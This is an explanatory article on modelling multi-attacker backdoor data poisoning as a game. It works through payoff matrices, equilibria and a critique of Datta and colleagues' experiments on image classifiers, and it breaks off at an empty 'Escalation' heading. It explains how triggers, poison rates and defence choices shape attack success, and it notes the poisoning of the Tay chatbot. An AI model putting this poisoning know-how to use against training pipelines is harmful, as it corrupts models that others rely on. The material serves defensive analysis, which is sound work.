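# Modelling multi-attacker data poisoning as a game: payoffs, architecture and defence choices, and equilibria

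## Backdoors, shared training data and games in matrix form

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker can contribute some bad examples and wait for somebody to train on them, without breaking into the computer that trains the model.

A backdoor attack is a selective kind of data poisoning. The attacker chooses a pattern, called the trigger, and a target label, then contributes training examples that pair the two. The resulting model classifies ordinary inputs normally but assigns the target label to inputs that carry the trigger.

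Several people may plant backdoors in the same training data without knowing of one another. How well each backdoor works then depends on what the others contributed and on which model and defence the person training the model chose. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on everyone's choices, offers a way to describe this contest and work out which choices the parties might settle on.

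### Why strangers share a training set

Most developers get some of their training data from others, by paying crowds of online workers, scraping the web, or taking part in collaborative learning, in which several organisations or devices contribute to one model. *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) lists financial market data, social networks and image sets scraped from Google Images among the settings where there could plausibly be more than one attacker.

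Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. A tiny fraction may be enough. In slides that cover generative AI, Vassilev puts the share of poisoned data that can cause failures at about 0.001%.

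In the simplest arrangement, contributors hand over their data and one defender trains on the pooled data. Federated learning is less transparent because participants keep their data and send a central server only their updates to the model. *ProtegoFed* (2026), a study of federated instruction tuning, describes an attacker who takes no part in training but supplies poisoned question-and-answer pairs, which honest participants unknowingly collect. Most of the data across the system may be clean even when most of the data held by a few participants is poisoned.

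Few poisoning incidents are documented, because an attacker needs some control over the training process. Vassilev and colleagues list three. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after Twitter users poisoned it in less than 24 hours of conversation. Spammers sent millions of emails in several attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, which caused the service to misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent. None of these accounts describes rival attackers planting backdoors in one dataset, so the case for studying that contest rests on how open the data pools are.

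### Backdoors and plain sabotage

Some attackers poison data simply to make the model perform badly, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early example, researchers designed spam filled with long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it would start to block real messages. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the defender can usually detect such an attack by monitoring ordinary performance measures, which drop sharply.

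A backdoor barely changes those measures. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the attack with a street-sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign had a particular sticker on it. With triggers such as a yellow Post-it note, accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Their attacker had more power than someone who only contributes data, because the victim had outsourced all of the training to a malicious party, but the attack still worked mainly by adding training examples with the trigger and a false label. They contrasted this with an earlier attack on collaborative learning, in which poisoning 10% of the training data led the model to misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. A routine check on held-out data would probably have exposed that earlier attack.

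Two numbers therefore describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without triggers. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of an attacker's triggered test inputs that the model assigns to that attacker's target label. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of backdoors planted by several participants in federated learning, write it as a probability over test inputs *x* with true label *y*:

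ASR = Pr[ f(x with trigger) = y* | y ≠ y* ],

where *f* is the model and *y\** the target label. The condition on the right matters. A picture of a bird that the model labels "bird" is no success for an attacker whose target label is "bird", and counting such pictures would flatter the attack.

A successful attacker achieves both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate (ASR). *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021) reports a clean accuracy of 92.6% and an ASR of 92.5% when a single attacker poisons CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

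### Why backdoor attackers get in each other's way

Suppose two people who don't know of each other both want to make a company's spam filter useless. Every message that one of them plants also helps the other.

Now suppose that both attackers plant backdoors in a street-sign dataset. One wants the model to classify stop signs with a yellow square as speed limit signs, and the other wants it to classify stop signs with a blue dot as yield signs. Neither benefits from the other's success. Datta and Shadbolt note that attackers who want to lower accuracy can share one general objective, whereas each backdoor attacker has an individual objective tied to a particular trigger and target label.

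Attackers with separate goals conflict only if one attacker's examples weaken the model's response to the other's trigger. A model could in principle learn both the yellow square and the blue dot, and if it learned both perfectly, the attackers could ignore each other. Datta and colleagues reported a conflict in their experiments, where each attacker's ASR shrank as more attackers joined. They called this the backfiring effect.

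Adding attackers has the opposite effect when they all share the same goal. Lian and colleagues compared one malicious participant with several who used the same complete trigger. Across the 30 configurations in which they measured this, the additional attackers raised ASR in every repetition, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. They also added more poisoned updates, and Lian and colleagues criticise earlier work for attributing the effect of that larger budget to clever trigger design. Predicting the effect of more attackers therefore requires knowing whether their aims agree and whether the total amount of poison grows with their number.

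Attackers with different triggers are not necessarily rivals either. In some of the attacks in the same review, each malicious participant has its own trigger and target label, but the participants are carrying out a common plan. Attackers are rivals only if each cares solely about its own backdoor.

In 2021, Siddhartha Datta, Giulio Lovisotto, Ivan Martinovic and Nigel Shadbolt at Oxford modelled a game in which attackers who do not collude contribute to one data pool and a defender trains on it. They used the backfiring effect to build defences, one of which simulates additional attackers. Datta and Shadbolt extended the game in 2022 so that the defender chooses a model architecture as well as a defence and the attackers may coordinate, and they report a Nash equilibrium for this version. They say that in earlier research on federated learning, a single adversary typically controlled all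 the malicious participants, and they describe their own work as among the first to examine attackers whose objectives conflict.

### A game in a two-by-two table

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies, called a strategy profile. Each player chooses without knowing the others' choices. A two-player game can be written as a matrix, with one player's strategies as rows, the other's as columns, and one cell per profile.

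Poisoning fits this form fairly well because attackers submit their data before they know the defence, and the defender trains without knowing which examples are poisoned. The fit is imperfect because the defender acts second and can inspect the joint dataset. If the defender could infer the attackers' strategy from that data, the game would be sequential.

This example has one attacker and one defender, and its numbers are invented. The attacker uses either a patch trigger (a small square in the corner of the image) or a spread trigger (a faint pattern over the whole image). The defender either augments the training images, distorting and mixing them to make fixed patterns less reliable, or filters them, removing examples that look odd. The first number in each cell is the attacker's payoff, the ASR in per cent. The second is the defender's payoff, 100 minus the ASR.

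| | Augmentation | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch trigger** | 40, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Spread trigger** | 80, 20 | 20, 80 |

Filtering gives the defender a payoff of 70 against a patch trigger and 80 against a spread trigger, compared with 60 and 20 for augmentation. Filtering is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the other players do, and here it is strictly better in both rows. The attacker has no dominant strategy, because the spread trigger does better against augmentation and the patch does better against filtering. But an attacker who can infer that the defender will filter should use the patch.

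That leads to the top right cell, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the attacker switches, the ASR falls from 30 to 20. If the defender switches, the defender's payoff falls from 70 to 60. The equilibrium is pure, meaning that each player uses one strategy with certainty. The attacker would most prefer the bottom left cell, where the ASR is 80, but the defender would then switch to filtering.

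The same cell is also a saddle point if we consider only the ASRs. Its ASR of 30 is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row, so it is the attacker's best result against filtering and the defender's best against the patch. Whatever the other side does, the attacker can guarantee an ASR of at least 30 by using the patch, and the defender can keep it to at most 30 by filtering.

### When no cell is stable

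Suppose the other entries stay the same but the filter misses patch triggers, so that the ASR in the top right cell is 60 and the defender's payoff there is 40. Filtering is then no longer dominant. If the defender filters, the attacker prefers the patch, and against the patch the defender prefers augmentation. Against augmentation the attacker prefers the spread trigger, and against the spread trigger the defender prefers filtering again. In every cell one player would gain by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium and no saddle point.

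The game still has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. If the defender uses each defence half the time, the patch yields an average ASR of ½ × 40 + ½ × 60 = 50 and the spread trigger yields ½ × 80 + ½ × 20 = 50, so the attacker cannot gain by favouring either. If the attacker uses the patch three times in four, augmentation leaves an average ASR of ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 80 = 50 and filtering leaves ¾ × 60 + ¼ × 20 = 50, so the defender cannot gain by favouring either. With one fixed strategy, the attacker could guarantee an ASR of only 40 and the defender could hold it only to 60, whereas with these mixtures each can guarantee 50. A defender who trains just one model mixes by picking the defence at random before training and keeping the choice secret.

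### What the sum of the payoffs does

In both versions of the example, the two payoffs add up to 100 in every cell, so the game is constant-sum. A constant-sum game is zero-sum if the constant is zero. Subtracting 100 from each of the defender's payoffs, so that 70 becomes −30, makes the game zero-sum without changing its equilibria, because the differences between the defender's payoffs stay the same. Datta and Shadbolt also use a constant-sum game, with payoffs that add up to 1, and they look for an equilibrium as a saddle point.

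Assuming a constant sum at all is much stronger, because it implies that the defender cares only about ASR. Suppose that, in the original table, filtering also lowers clean accuracy by 15 points, and the defender values each of those points as much as a point of ASR. The defender's payoff from filtering against the patch falls to 55, below the 60 from augmentation, though filtering remains far better against the spread trigger. The defender therefore no longer has a dominant strategy, and the game has no pure equilibrium. Because the ASRs have not changed, a table of ASRs alone would still show a saddle point at 30.

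Having more than one attacker also complicates the analysis. One option is to treat all attackers as a single side whose payoff is their mean ASR, called the collective ASR. At a saddle point of that matrix, the attackers cannot raise their collective ASR against the defender's choice. However, one attacker may still be able to raise its own ASR by a change that lowers the average. A Nash equilibrium among separate attackers requires that no attacker can raise its own ASR by changing only its own strategy.

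Applying these ideas to real poisoning takes four steps. The first is to specify who plays, what each player can choose and what each wants. The second is to fill each cell of the matrix by poisoning a dataset, training a model on it and testing the result, because no formula gives the ASR for a particular mix of triggers, architecture and defence. The third is to find the matrix's dominant strategies and its equilibria, pure or mixed. The fourth is to check the answer, because every entry carries experimental error, and an error of a few points or a missing strategy can move an equilibrium to another cell.

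## Specifying the players, their choices and their payoffs

In the game that Datta and Shadbolt presented at a 2022 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, N attackers face one defender for a single turn. Each attacker contributes 80% of its private dataset to a joint dataset and keeps the rest. The defender then trains a model on the joint dataset. Each attacker's payoff is its attack success rate (ASR) on the images it kept.

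The notation allows for several defenders, but Datta and Shadbolt analyse only one. Honest contributors are not players, because they have nothing to choose. The model treats them as part of the defender, who simply contributes a larger share of the data.

### What each side knows

An attacker knows its own images, labels and method of making triggers, but nothing about the other contributions. The defender can inspect every contribution but does not know which examples are poisoned.

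Datta and Shadbolt also write that each attacker optimises its choices against those of all the others. This is hard to square with attackers who know only their own data. An attacker can respond to rivals only if it has some idea of how many there are and what they are likely to do. Game theorists usually handle this with a game of incomplete information, in which each player maximises its average payoff over the situations it considers possible. An attacker who thinks it equally likely that it is alone or that it has four rivals would rank its strategies by

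½ × (ASR when alone) + ½ × (ASR with four rivals).

Datta and Shadbolt instead compute payoffs for a fixed number of attackers, so their equilibrium applies to attackers who have correctly guessed that number.

Some defences depend on what the defender knows. *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022), a follow-up with the same payoff formulas, also considers a defender who knows which contributor is asking for a prediction. This defender can train one model per contributor, each on everybody else's data, and answer each contributor with the model that never saw that contributor's triggers. This strategy isn't available if requests are anonymous. It also fails if two attackers agree on a trigger and target label, as Datta and colleagues noted in 2021, and one attacker with several accounts could get round it in the same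 way.

### Strategy sets

An attacker's strategy has four parts and the defender's has two. The last column of the table lists the options used in the 2022 experiments with five attackers. Most of the entries in the published payoff matrix come from those experiments.

| Player | Choice | Meaning | Options with five attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Perturbation rate ε | Chance that the trigger replaces any given pixel | 0.15, 0.55, 0.95 |
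| Attacker | Poison rate p | Share of the attacker's own contribution that it poisons | 0.55 |
| Attacker | Target label | Label that the attacker wants | Airplane, bird, deer, frog, ship |
| Attacker | Attack algorithm b | Method of generating the trigger | Random pixels, or patterns pushed far apart from one another |
| Defender | Architecture r | Type and size of network | ResNet-18 |
| Defender | Defence s | Change to the data or training | None, or backdoor adversarial training |

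Separating ε from p improved on the 2021 game, in which Datta and colleagues used a single number for the share of images an attacker poisons, the area its trigger covers and the density of changed pixels within that area. An attacker could not contribute more poisoned images without also making its trigger more conspicuous, so a change in ASR could have come from either change.

An attacker controls its poison rate but not its real poison rate, the share of the whole joint dataset that it has poisoned. If the defender supplies a share V of the data and the attackers split the rest equally, the real poison rate is

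ρ = (1 − V) × p / N.

With V = 0.1 and p = 0.4, each attacker poisons 7.2% of the joint dataset when there are five attackers and 3.6% when there are ten. Unless the experimenter adjusts for this, adding attackers also weakens each one's attack because each poisons a smaller share of the data.

Datta and Shadbolt say that attackers prefer a low poison rate because it is stealthier, but the payoffs don't penalise a higher rate.

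Elsewhere in the 2022 paper, Datta and Shadbolt consider many more options for the defender. They tested ten architectures, with between 15,722 and almost 129 million parameters, and four defences: data augmentation, backdoor adversarial training and two methods that look for suspicious training examples and remove them. With "no defence" as a fifth option, that makes 50 combinations. But the matrix from which they read their equilibrium has only two columns, one without a defence and one with, so it doesn't include the choice of architecture, even though that is formally part of the defender's strategy.

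The full game would have about 1.2 billion strategy profiles, each requiring a trained model. The options in the table give each attacker 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 strategies at a fixed poison rate. Five attackers therefore have 30⁵, or 24.3 million, combinations, and the defender has 50 options for each. If the attackers are interchangeable, so that it doesn't matter which of them does what, about 14 million profiles remain.

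Datta and Shadbolt reduce this by describing the attackers' choices as a group. One row of their matrix stands for all attackers choosing the same target label, and another for attackers using random triggers. This is reasonable if the attackers act as a team. A lone attacker, however, can choose only its own label, such as "deer", and can't make the others choose it too. To find out whether separate attackers would keep a common label, an experimenter has to measure what happens when one of them switches to another.

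Checking whether a single strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium takes far fewer runs than evaluating the full game. If all five attackers are interchangeable and use the same strategy, the check takes 79 runs: one for the profile itself, 29 in which a single attacker switches strategy and 49 in which the defender switches. These runs would test only that profile, but they would cover every switch by a single player, which is all the Nash condition requires.

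### The payoff formulas

Write ASRᵢ for the attack success rate of attacker *i*. It depends on the whole strategy profile, including the other attackers' choices. The payoffs are

attacker *i*: πᵢ = ASRᵢ

defender: π_d = 1 − m, where m = (ASR₁ + … + ASR_N) / N.

The mean m is the collective ASR.

For example, in one of their five-attacker games, Datta and Shadbolt gave every attacker a random trigger with ε = 0.55 and used no defence. The attacker targeting the label "bird" had an ASR of 62.2%, the two targeting "deer" had 16.4% and 8.3%, the one targeting "frog" had 10.8% and the one targeting "ship" had 4.8%. The collective ASR is the mean of these, 20.5%, so the defender's payoff is 79.5%. That payoff would be the same if the "bird" and "ship" attackers swapped ASRs.

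The measured ASRs count images that already belong to the attacker's target class, about one test image in ten. Datta and Shadbolt acknowledge this and suggest subtracting a constant 0.1 for a fairer figure. This subtraction would leave the equilibria unchanged.

The constant does not, however, distinguish a model that ignores the trigger and labels every image correctly from one that labels triggered images at random. Both have a raw ASR of 10%, although most defenders would much prefer the first. Leaving out the images that already belong to the target class separates the two, because the first model's ASR drops to 0% while the second's stays at about 10%.

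### Is the game zero-sum?

Datta and Shadbolt call the game zero-sum, arguing that the gains and losses cancel out. This is correct up to a constant if the attackers count as one team with payoff m, because the payoffs then always sum to 1.

With separate attackers the total is different. The attackers' payoffs add up to Nm, so all N + 1 payoffs add up to

Nm + (1 − m) = 1 + (N − 1)m.

This is constant when N = 1. Otherwise it rises with m, from 1 when every attack fails to N when every attack succeeds. Three of the measured games, all with ε = 0.55, random triggers and no defence, give very different totals:

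| Target labels of the five attackers | Attackers' payoffs added up | Defender's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 0.331 | 0.934 | 1.265 |
| Two the same | 1.025 | 0.795 | 1.820 |
| All the same | 4.684 | 0.063 | 4.747 |

From the first row to the last, the attackers gain 4.35 in total and the defender loses 0.87. The attackers' combined payoff is not fixed, and they can all do better at once.

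The claim holds formally if the defender's payoff is rescaled. Multiplying that payoff by N and subtracting N gives −Nm, which is minus the sum of the ASRs, so the payoffs in every cell total zero. Neither multiplying payoffs by a positive number nor adding a constant changes the defender's incentives.

The rescued claim is much less useful than it would be with two players. Any game becomes zero-sum if we add a player whose payoff is minus everyone else's total, and the useful result, the minimax theorem, applies only to two-player games. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the most one side can guarantee itself by randomising equals the least to which the other side can hold it. All equilibria of such a game therefore have the same value.

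A small invented game shows how this fails with two attackers. Each attacker uses either a patch trigger or a spread trigger, and the defender blocks one of the two kinds. Triggers of different kinds interfere with each other, so both attackers have an ASR of 100% if they use the same kind and the defender blocks the other, and 0% otherwise.

If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose which kind to block, the attackers succeed at most half the time, so the defender can hold the collective ASR to 50%, but no lower. The attackers, who don't communicate, can each toss a coin of their own. They then both pick patches a quarter of the time and both pick spread triggers a quarter of the time, so they succeed in a quarter of cases whichever kind the defender blocks. No other independent randomisation guarantees more. If the theorem applied, the 25% the attackers can guarantee would equal the 50%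 the defender can hold them to.

The equilibria also differ in their collective ASR. In one, every player chooses by coin toss and the ASR is 25%. In another, both attackers use patches, the defender blocks patches, and the ASR is 0%. This second profile is an equilibrium because an attacker who switches alone only creates a mismatch with the other attacker, and the defender can't reduce the ASR any further.

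If the attackers could share one coin toss and keep it secret from the defender, they would use the same kind as each other every time and secure 50%. They would then be a single player, and the theorem would hold again. So the two-player theory fits attackers who can coordinate even their random choices, but the original premise was that the attackers don't collude.

### Different results with the same mean

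The collective ASR is 20% if one attacker has an ASR of 100% and the other four have 0%, and also if all five have 20%. The defender's payoff is 80% in both cases, even though one attacker's backdoor always works in the first.

Something similar happened in the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10. Five attackers started with a poison rate of 0.2, and then one of them doubled its rate to 0.4. Datta and colleagues report that its ASR rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, while the ASRs of three of the other four collapsed. The mean ASR rose only from 12.7% to 13.6%, so by that measure the defender lost less than one point.

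A defender who fears any working backdoor could use the maximum instead:

π_d = 1 − max(ASR₁, …, ASR_N).

This suits a system such as a face-recognition lock, which fails if one intruder gets in. A defender who thinks some backdoors are worse than others could minimise the sum of hᵢ × ASRᵢ, where the weight hᵢ reflects how often people will use attacker i's trigger and how much damage each success does.

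The choice of measure can change which defence is best. The table below compares two of the 2022 games, one without a defence and one with backdoor adversarial training. In both, the attackers make the same choices as in the worked example. All values are ASRs in per cent.

| | Bird | Deer | Deer | Frog | Ship | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 62.2 | 16.4 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 20.5 | 62.2 |
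| **Backdoor adversarial training** | 7.2 | 23.0 | 14.7 | 38.4 | 7.0 | 18.1 | 38.4 |

The defence lowers the mean by 2.4 points and the maximum by 23.8, so a defender who looks only at the mean might see little reason to use it. But the defence also raises the ASR of the "frog" attacker from 10.8% to 38.4%. Suppose this attacker's backdoor does *h* times as much harm as each of the others. The weighted sum is then 91.7 + 10.8*h* without the defence and 51.9 + 38.4*h* with it. The two are equal at *h* ≈ 1.44, and if *h* is larger, the defender should leave the defence off.

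If the defender's payoff instead uses the maximum, or weights that the attackers' team doesn't share, then the team's payoff and the defender's no longer add up to a constant. A table of collective ASRs is then not enough to find an equilibrium.

Taking the mean or the sum of the attackers' success rates (ASRs) ranks the defender's options identically when the number of attackers is fixed, but the two measures can disagree about whether adding attackers leaves the defender better off. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, Datta and colleagues measured a mean (collective) ASR of 22.3% with five attackers and 12.7% with ten. The sum rose slightly, from 1.12 to 1.27, though much of an ASR near 10% is chance. The additional attackers therefore leave a defender who cares about the average attacker better off, but not one who cares about total damage.

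### What "mean ± std" measures

Datta and Shadbolt write the attackers' collective payoff as a mean ± a standard deviation. The standard deviation measures the spread across the attackers in one game, whereas ± in experimental papers usually shows how much a number might change if the experiment were repeated. They write the defender's payoff as (1 − mean) ± the same standard deviation, though the single defender has only one payoff.

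The spread across attackers and the variation in collective ASR between runs can be completely different. If two attackers have ASRs of 100% and 0% on one trained model and 0% and 100% on a second, the spread across attackers is 50 points each time, but the collective ASR is 50% in both runs. If the ASRs are 20% and 20% on the first model and 80% and 80% on the second, there is no spread across attackers, but the collective ASR differs by 60 points between runs. To report both quantities, an experimenter would train several models with different random seeds, give the spread across attackers for each model, and separately give the standard deviation of the models' mean ASRs.

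Datta and Shadbolt set the random seed to 3407 for everything except steps that had to differ between attackers, such as generating triggers. Their ± therefore doesn't measure how much the results would vary with the seed. It reflects both differences between attackers and noise from small test sets. With 1,000 attackers sharing 90% of a 60,000-image dataset, each has about a dozen test images. If an attacker's true ASR were 10%, its measured ASR would vary with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

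In the main results table of the 2021 paper, Datta and colleagues define the standard deviation as the spread across the N attackers' ASRs, yet they list 45.8 ± 8.96 for data augmentation against a single attacker on CIFAR-10. A single ASR has no spread, so this ± must measure something else, perhaps variation between repeated runs.

When read correctly, the ± is sometimes enough to reconstruct the individual results. ASRs lie between 0 and 1, so the square of an ASR is never larger than the ASR. If the mean ASR is m, the variance across attackers therefore can't exceed m(1 − m), and it reaches this limit only if every ASR is exactly 0 or 1. For m = 0.2, the limit is 0.16, a standard deviation of 0.4.

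In their follow-up, Datta and Shadbolt tested deep ensembles, which train several networks independently and combine their predictions. They report collective ASRs of 50.0 ± 50.0 with two attackers, 20.0 ± 40.0 with five and 10.0 ± 30.0 with ten. Each spread is the largest possible for its mean, so in each game one attacker succeeded every time and the rest never did.

The winner may have been lucky. A broken model that gave every triggered image the same label would produce this pattern, because the attacker who happened to want that label would win everything. The ensembles labelled only 8% to 11% of the triggered images correctly, and a model that always gave the same label would get about 10% right with ten classes.

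In the same follow-up, the results for ε = 1 show exactly how many attackers succeeded. At that setting the trigger replaces the entire image, so all of one attacker's triggered images are identical and the model must give them the same label. Each attacker's ASR is therefore either 0% or 100%. With ten attackers, four of the five poison rates gave a collective ASR of 0.1 ± 0.316, which means one attacker had an ASR of 100% and the other nine had 0%. (The ± is slightly larger than the 30.0 points above because this calculation divides by N − 1 rather than N.) With a hundred attackers, between eight and ten had an ASR of 100%. Random labelling would also give a mean near 0.1, and Datta and Shadbolt use it to explain the backfiring effect, but at this extreme setting no attacker had an ASR anywhere near 10%.

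### A defender who also values accuracy

Datta and Shadbolt give the defender a secondary objective of staying accurate on clean inputs, but they leave it out of the payoff and describe 1 − m as an approximation. The follow-up argues that the defender should also aim to have the model label triggered inputs correctly. If the model misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it as a sign other than the attacker's target, the attack has failed but the mistake is still dangerous.

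A more general payoff for the defender is

π_d = λA + μR − (w₁ASR₁ + … + w_N ASR_N),

where A is clean accuracy, R is the share of triggered inputs that the model labels correctly, and λ, μ and the wᵢ are weights that the defender has to choose. Setting λ and μ to zero and every wᵢ to 1/N gives the original payoff, apart from the constant 1.

Adding R to the defender's payoff can change which defence ranks higher. With five attackers on CIFAR-10, Datta and Shadbolt report a collective ASR of 0.1% for spectral signatures, a method that removes outliers from the training data, and 11.0% for data augmentation. The original payoff therefore favours spectral signatures. But with spectral signatures the model labelled only 10.6% of triggered images correctly, against 52.6% with augmentation. A defender should choose augmentation if they value one point of R at more than about a quarter of a point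 of collective ASR.

The weight on clean accuracy depends on how the model will be used. Suppose that a share *q* of all inputs carries a trigger, and that a successful attack does H times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Leaving other mistakes on triggered inputs aside, the expected harm per input is

(1 − q)(1 − A) + qHm.

One point of clean accuracy is then worth (1 − q)/(qH) points of collective ASR. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger (q = 0.001) and a successful attack is 100 times as bad as an ordinary mistake (H = 100), this ratio is about 10, so a defence that lowers clean accuracy by two points has to lower collective ASR by about 20 points to be worth using. If an attack is 10,000 times as bad, the ratio is about 0.1, and ignoring clean accuracy does little harm. How much a particular defence reduces clean accuracy has to be measured.

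The attackers' payoff in the game is ASR alone, although they may also care about clean accuracy, since a company is unlikely to deploy a model that works badly. If clean accuracy entered both payoffs, the two sides would share an interest in keeping it high, and a poison rate high enough to ruin the model would hurt them both.

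## Measuring what attackers gain when others attack too

An experimenter can measure how much rivals reduce an attacker's success by training the same kind of model several times with different numbers of attackers and comparing the resulting attack success rates (ASRs).

Datta and colleagues did this in 2021 with CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. The defender supplied 40% of the joint dataset, and the attackers divided the other 60% equally. Each attacker had its own pattern of randomly coloured pixels and a poison rate of 0.2, and the defender trained a ResNet-18 network without defences. The attackers all seem to have had the same target label, "bird" on CIFAR-10 and "2" on MNIST. All values in the table are percentages, and the real poison rates follow from how the data was split.

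| Attackers | Real poison rate of each | CIFAR-10: ASR of first attacker | CIFAR-10: collective ASR | MNIST: ASR of first attacker | MNIST: collective ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 45.3 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 24.4 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 14.1 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 11.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the first attacker's attack success rate (ASR) fell by almost half when a second attacker was added. With four rivals, its ASR was 10.0%, the same as random labelling would give. Ineffective triggers don't explain the drop, because each of the five triggers had an ASR of at least 85% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on MNIST when used alone.

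In another experiment, Datta and colleagues tested up to a hundred attackers. The collective ASR on CIFAR-10 was 92.5% with one attacker, 45.4% with two, 22.3% with five, 12.7% with ten and 9.3% with a hundred. On MNIST it fell from 96.3% to 5.1%. They describe the decline as linear, but it looks more as if the attackers share a fixed amount of success. Dividing 92.5 by the number of attackers gives 46.3 for two, 18.5 for five and 9.3 for ten.

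Results in the same paper also vary between experiments. Five attackers at a poison rate of 0.2 had a collective ASR of 12.7% on CIFAR-10 in one experiment and 22.3% in the other. In a third, four attackers who shared the label "bird" averaged 48.5%, whereas the table above has 13.1% for what looks like the same game. A difference of ten or twenty points between two cells may therefore mean very little, but the fall in ASR from one attacker to several is too large and too regular to be due to chance in a single run.

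The defender also lost accuracy when attacks backfired in these experiments. As the number of attackers rose from one to a hundred, clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.1% to 68.1% on MNIST, although poison made up 12% of the data throughout. A network can separate one frequently repeated pattern from ordinary images, so its false labels do little harm elsewhere. A hundred faint patterns with at most about 70 examples each are harder to recognise, and their false labels may then act as ordinary labelling errors. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a model that reproduced those errors in proportion would mislabel only about 12% of clean images.

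Datta and Shadbolt repeated the comparison in 2022 and added two datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs of objects). Attackers chose their target labels at random, and each trigger replaced about 55% of the pixels. The ± is again the spread across attackers.

| Dataset | ASR, one attacker | Collective ASR, 100 attackers | Triggered images labelled correctly, 100 attackers |
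|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 27.5 ± 22.2 | 10.5 ± 6.0 |
| SVHN | 98.1 | 12.3 ± 19.1 | 10.4 ± 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 12.1 ± 14.0 | 15.5 ± 4.6 |
| STL-10 | 100.0 | 12.6 ± 15.4 | 10.0 ± 10.2 |

On all four datasets, the attackers did far worse when others attacked too. The last column is less reassuring for the defender, because the model still got most triggered images wrong, though not in the way the attackers wanted.

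### Rivals or less poison?

In the 2021 design, the attackers split a fixed share of the data, so each one's actual poison rate fell from 12% with one attacker to 2.4% with five and 0.12% with a hundred. Collective ASR fell at roughly the same pace, so the results alone don't show whether the attackers interfered with each other or had too few poisoned examples each.

A single additional run would separate the two. For five attackers, the total fall in ASR splits into

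dilution = ASR(alone, 12%) − ASR(alone, 2.4%)

competition = ASR(alone, 2.4%) − ASR(with four rivals, 2.4% each).

The experiments lack a run in which a lone attacker poisons 2.4% of the data. Datta and colleagues did test each trigger on its own, but the first attacker's result was identical to its result in the one-attacker game, so that attacker evidently still poisoned the full 12%.

Some indirect evidence suggests that dilution alone doesn't explain the fall. In the 2022 experiments, a lone attacker reached 89.8% on CIFAR-10 with 264 poisoned images, or 0.44% of the data, which is less than a fifth of what each of the five attackers had in 2021. But the triggers weren't comparable, because in 2021 the poison rate also set the size of the trigger. At a rate of 0.2, a trigger changed at most about 4% of the image, against 55% in 2022, and a faint trigger may need many more examples.

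Li, He and colleagues (2024) provide a closer match in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*. They planted ten kinds of trigger in the same data and divided the poisoned images equally among them. When the poisoned images made up 10% of CIFAR-10, so that each trigger had 1%, most triggers had high ASRs despite the other nine. Ten attackers in the 2021 experiments had slightly more poison each, 1.2%, but a collective ASR of only 12.7%. When Li, He and colleagues poisoned only 0.2% of the data, about ten images per trigger, some triggers did much better than others, so dilution clearly matters at that level.

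They made things easier for the attackers in two ways, though. Their triggers were of different types, whereas the 2021 triggers were all random pixels. The coexistence result also comes from two labelling schemes, one that gives every poisoned image the same label and one that gives each original class its own false label. If all ten triggers followed the same scheme, the attackers weren't competing over labels.

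Datta and Shadbolt say they controlled for dilution by setting each attacker's real poison rate according to the largest number of attackers in the experiment and keeping it the same when fewer took part. In the comparison across four datasets, each attacker would then have poisoned 0.44% of the data whether it was alone or one of a hundred. If so, the fall from 89.8% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 is due entirely to the other 99 attackers.

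Other numbers in the same table are hard to square with that description. A hundred attackers who each poison 0.44% together poison 44% of the data. Datta and Shadbolt measured accuracy on a validation set, a fifth of the joint dataset that they kept out of training, and they say that poisoned images in it carried the attackers' labels. If the poison was spread evenly, the model could be right on at most the 56% of images that were clean plus the successful attacks among the other 44%. For MNIST the limit is

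56 + 0.44 × 27.5 = 68.1%,

but they report 99.7%. For CIFAR-10 the limit is 61.3% and they report 84.6%, slightly more than with one attacker.

Perhaps the validation images were clean after all. The reported accuracy would then be possible, though it would be surprising if losing nearly half of the clean training images didn't lower it. Or perhaps the total poison rate stayed at 0.44%, so that each of the hundred attackers had two or three poisoned images. This fits better with Datta and Shadbolt's explanation that accuracy was stable because the real poison rate was small. But in that case they didn't remove dilution, which could explain the whole result.

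A cleaner experiment would give one attacker a fixed number of poisoned images, add rivals by replacing clean images from the defender's share, and report the total amount of poison each time. A further run could add triggers to the rivals' images but keep the correct labels, to show whether the harm comes from the rivals' patterns or from their labels. Datta and colleagues use the same manipulation as a defence.

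### Escalation

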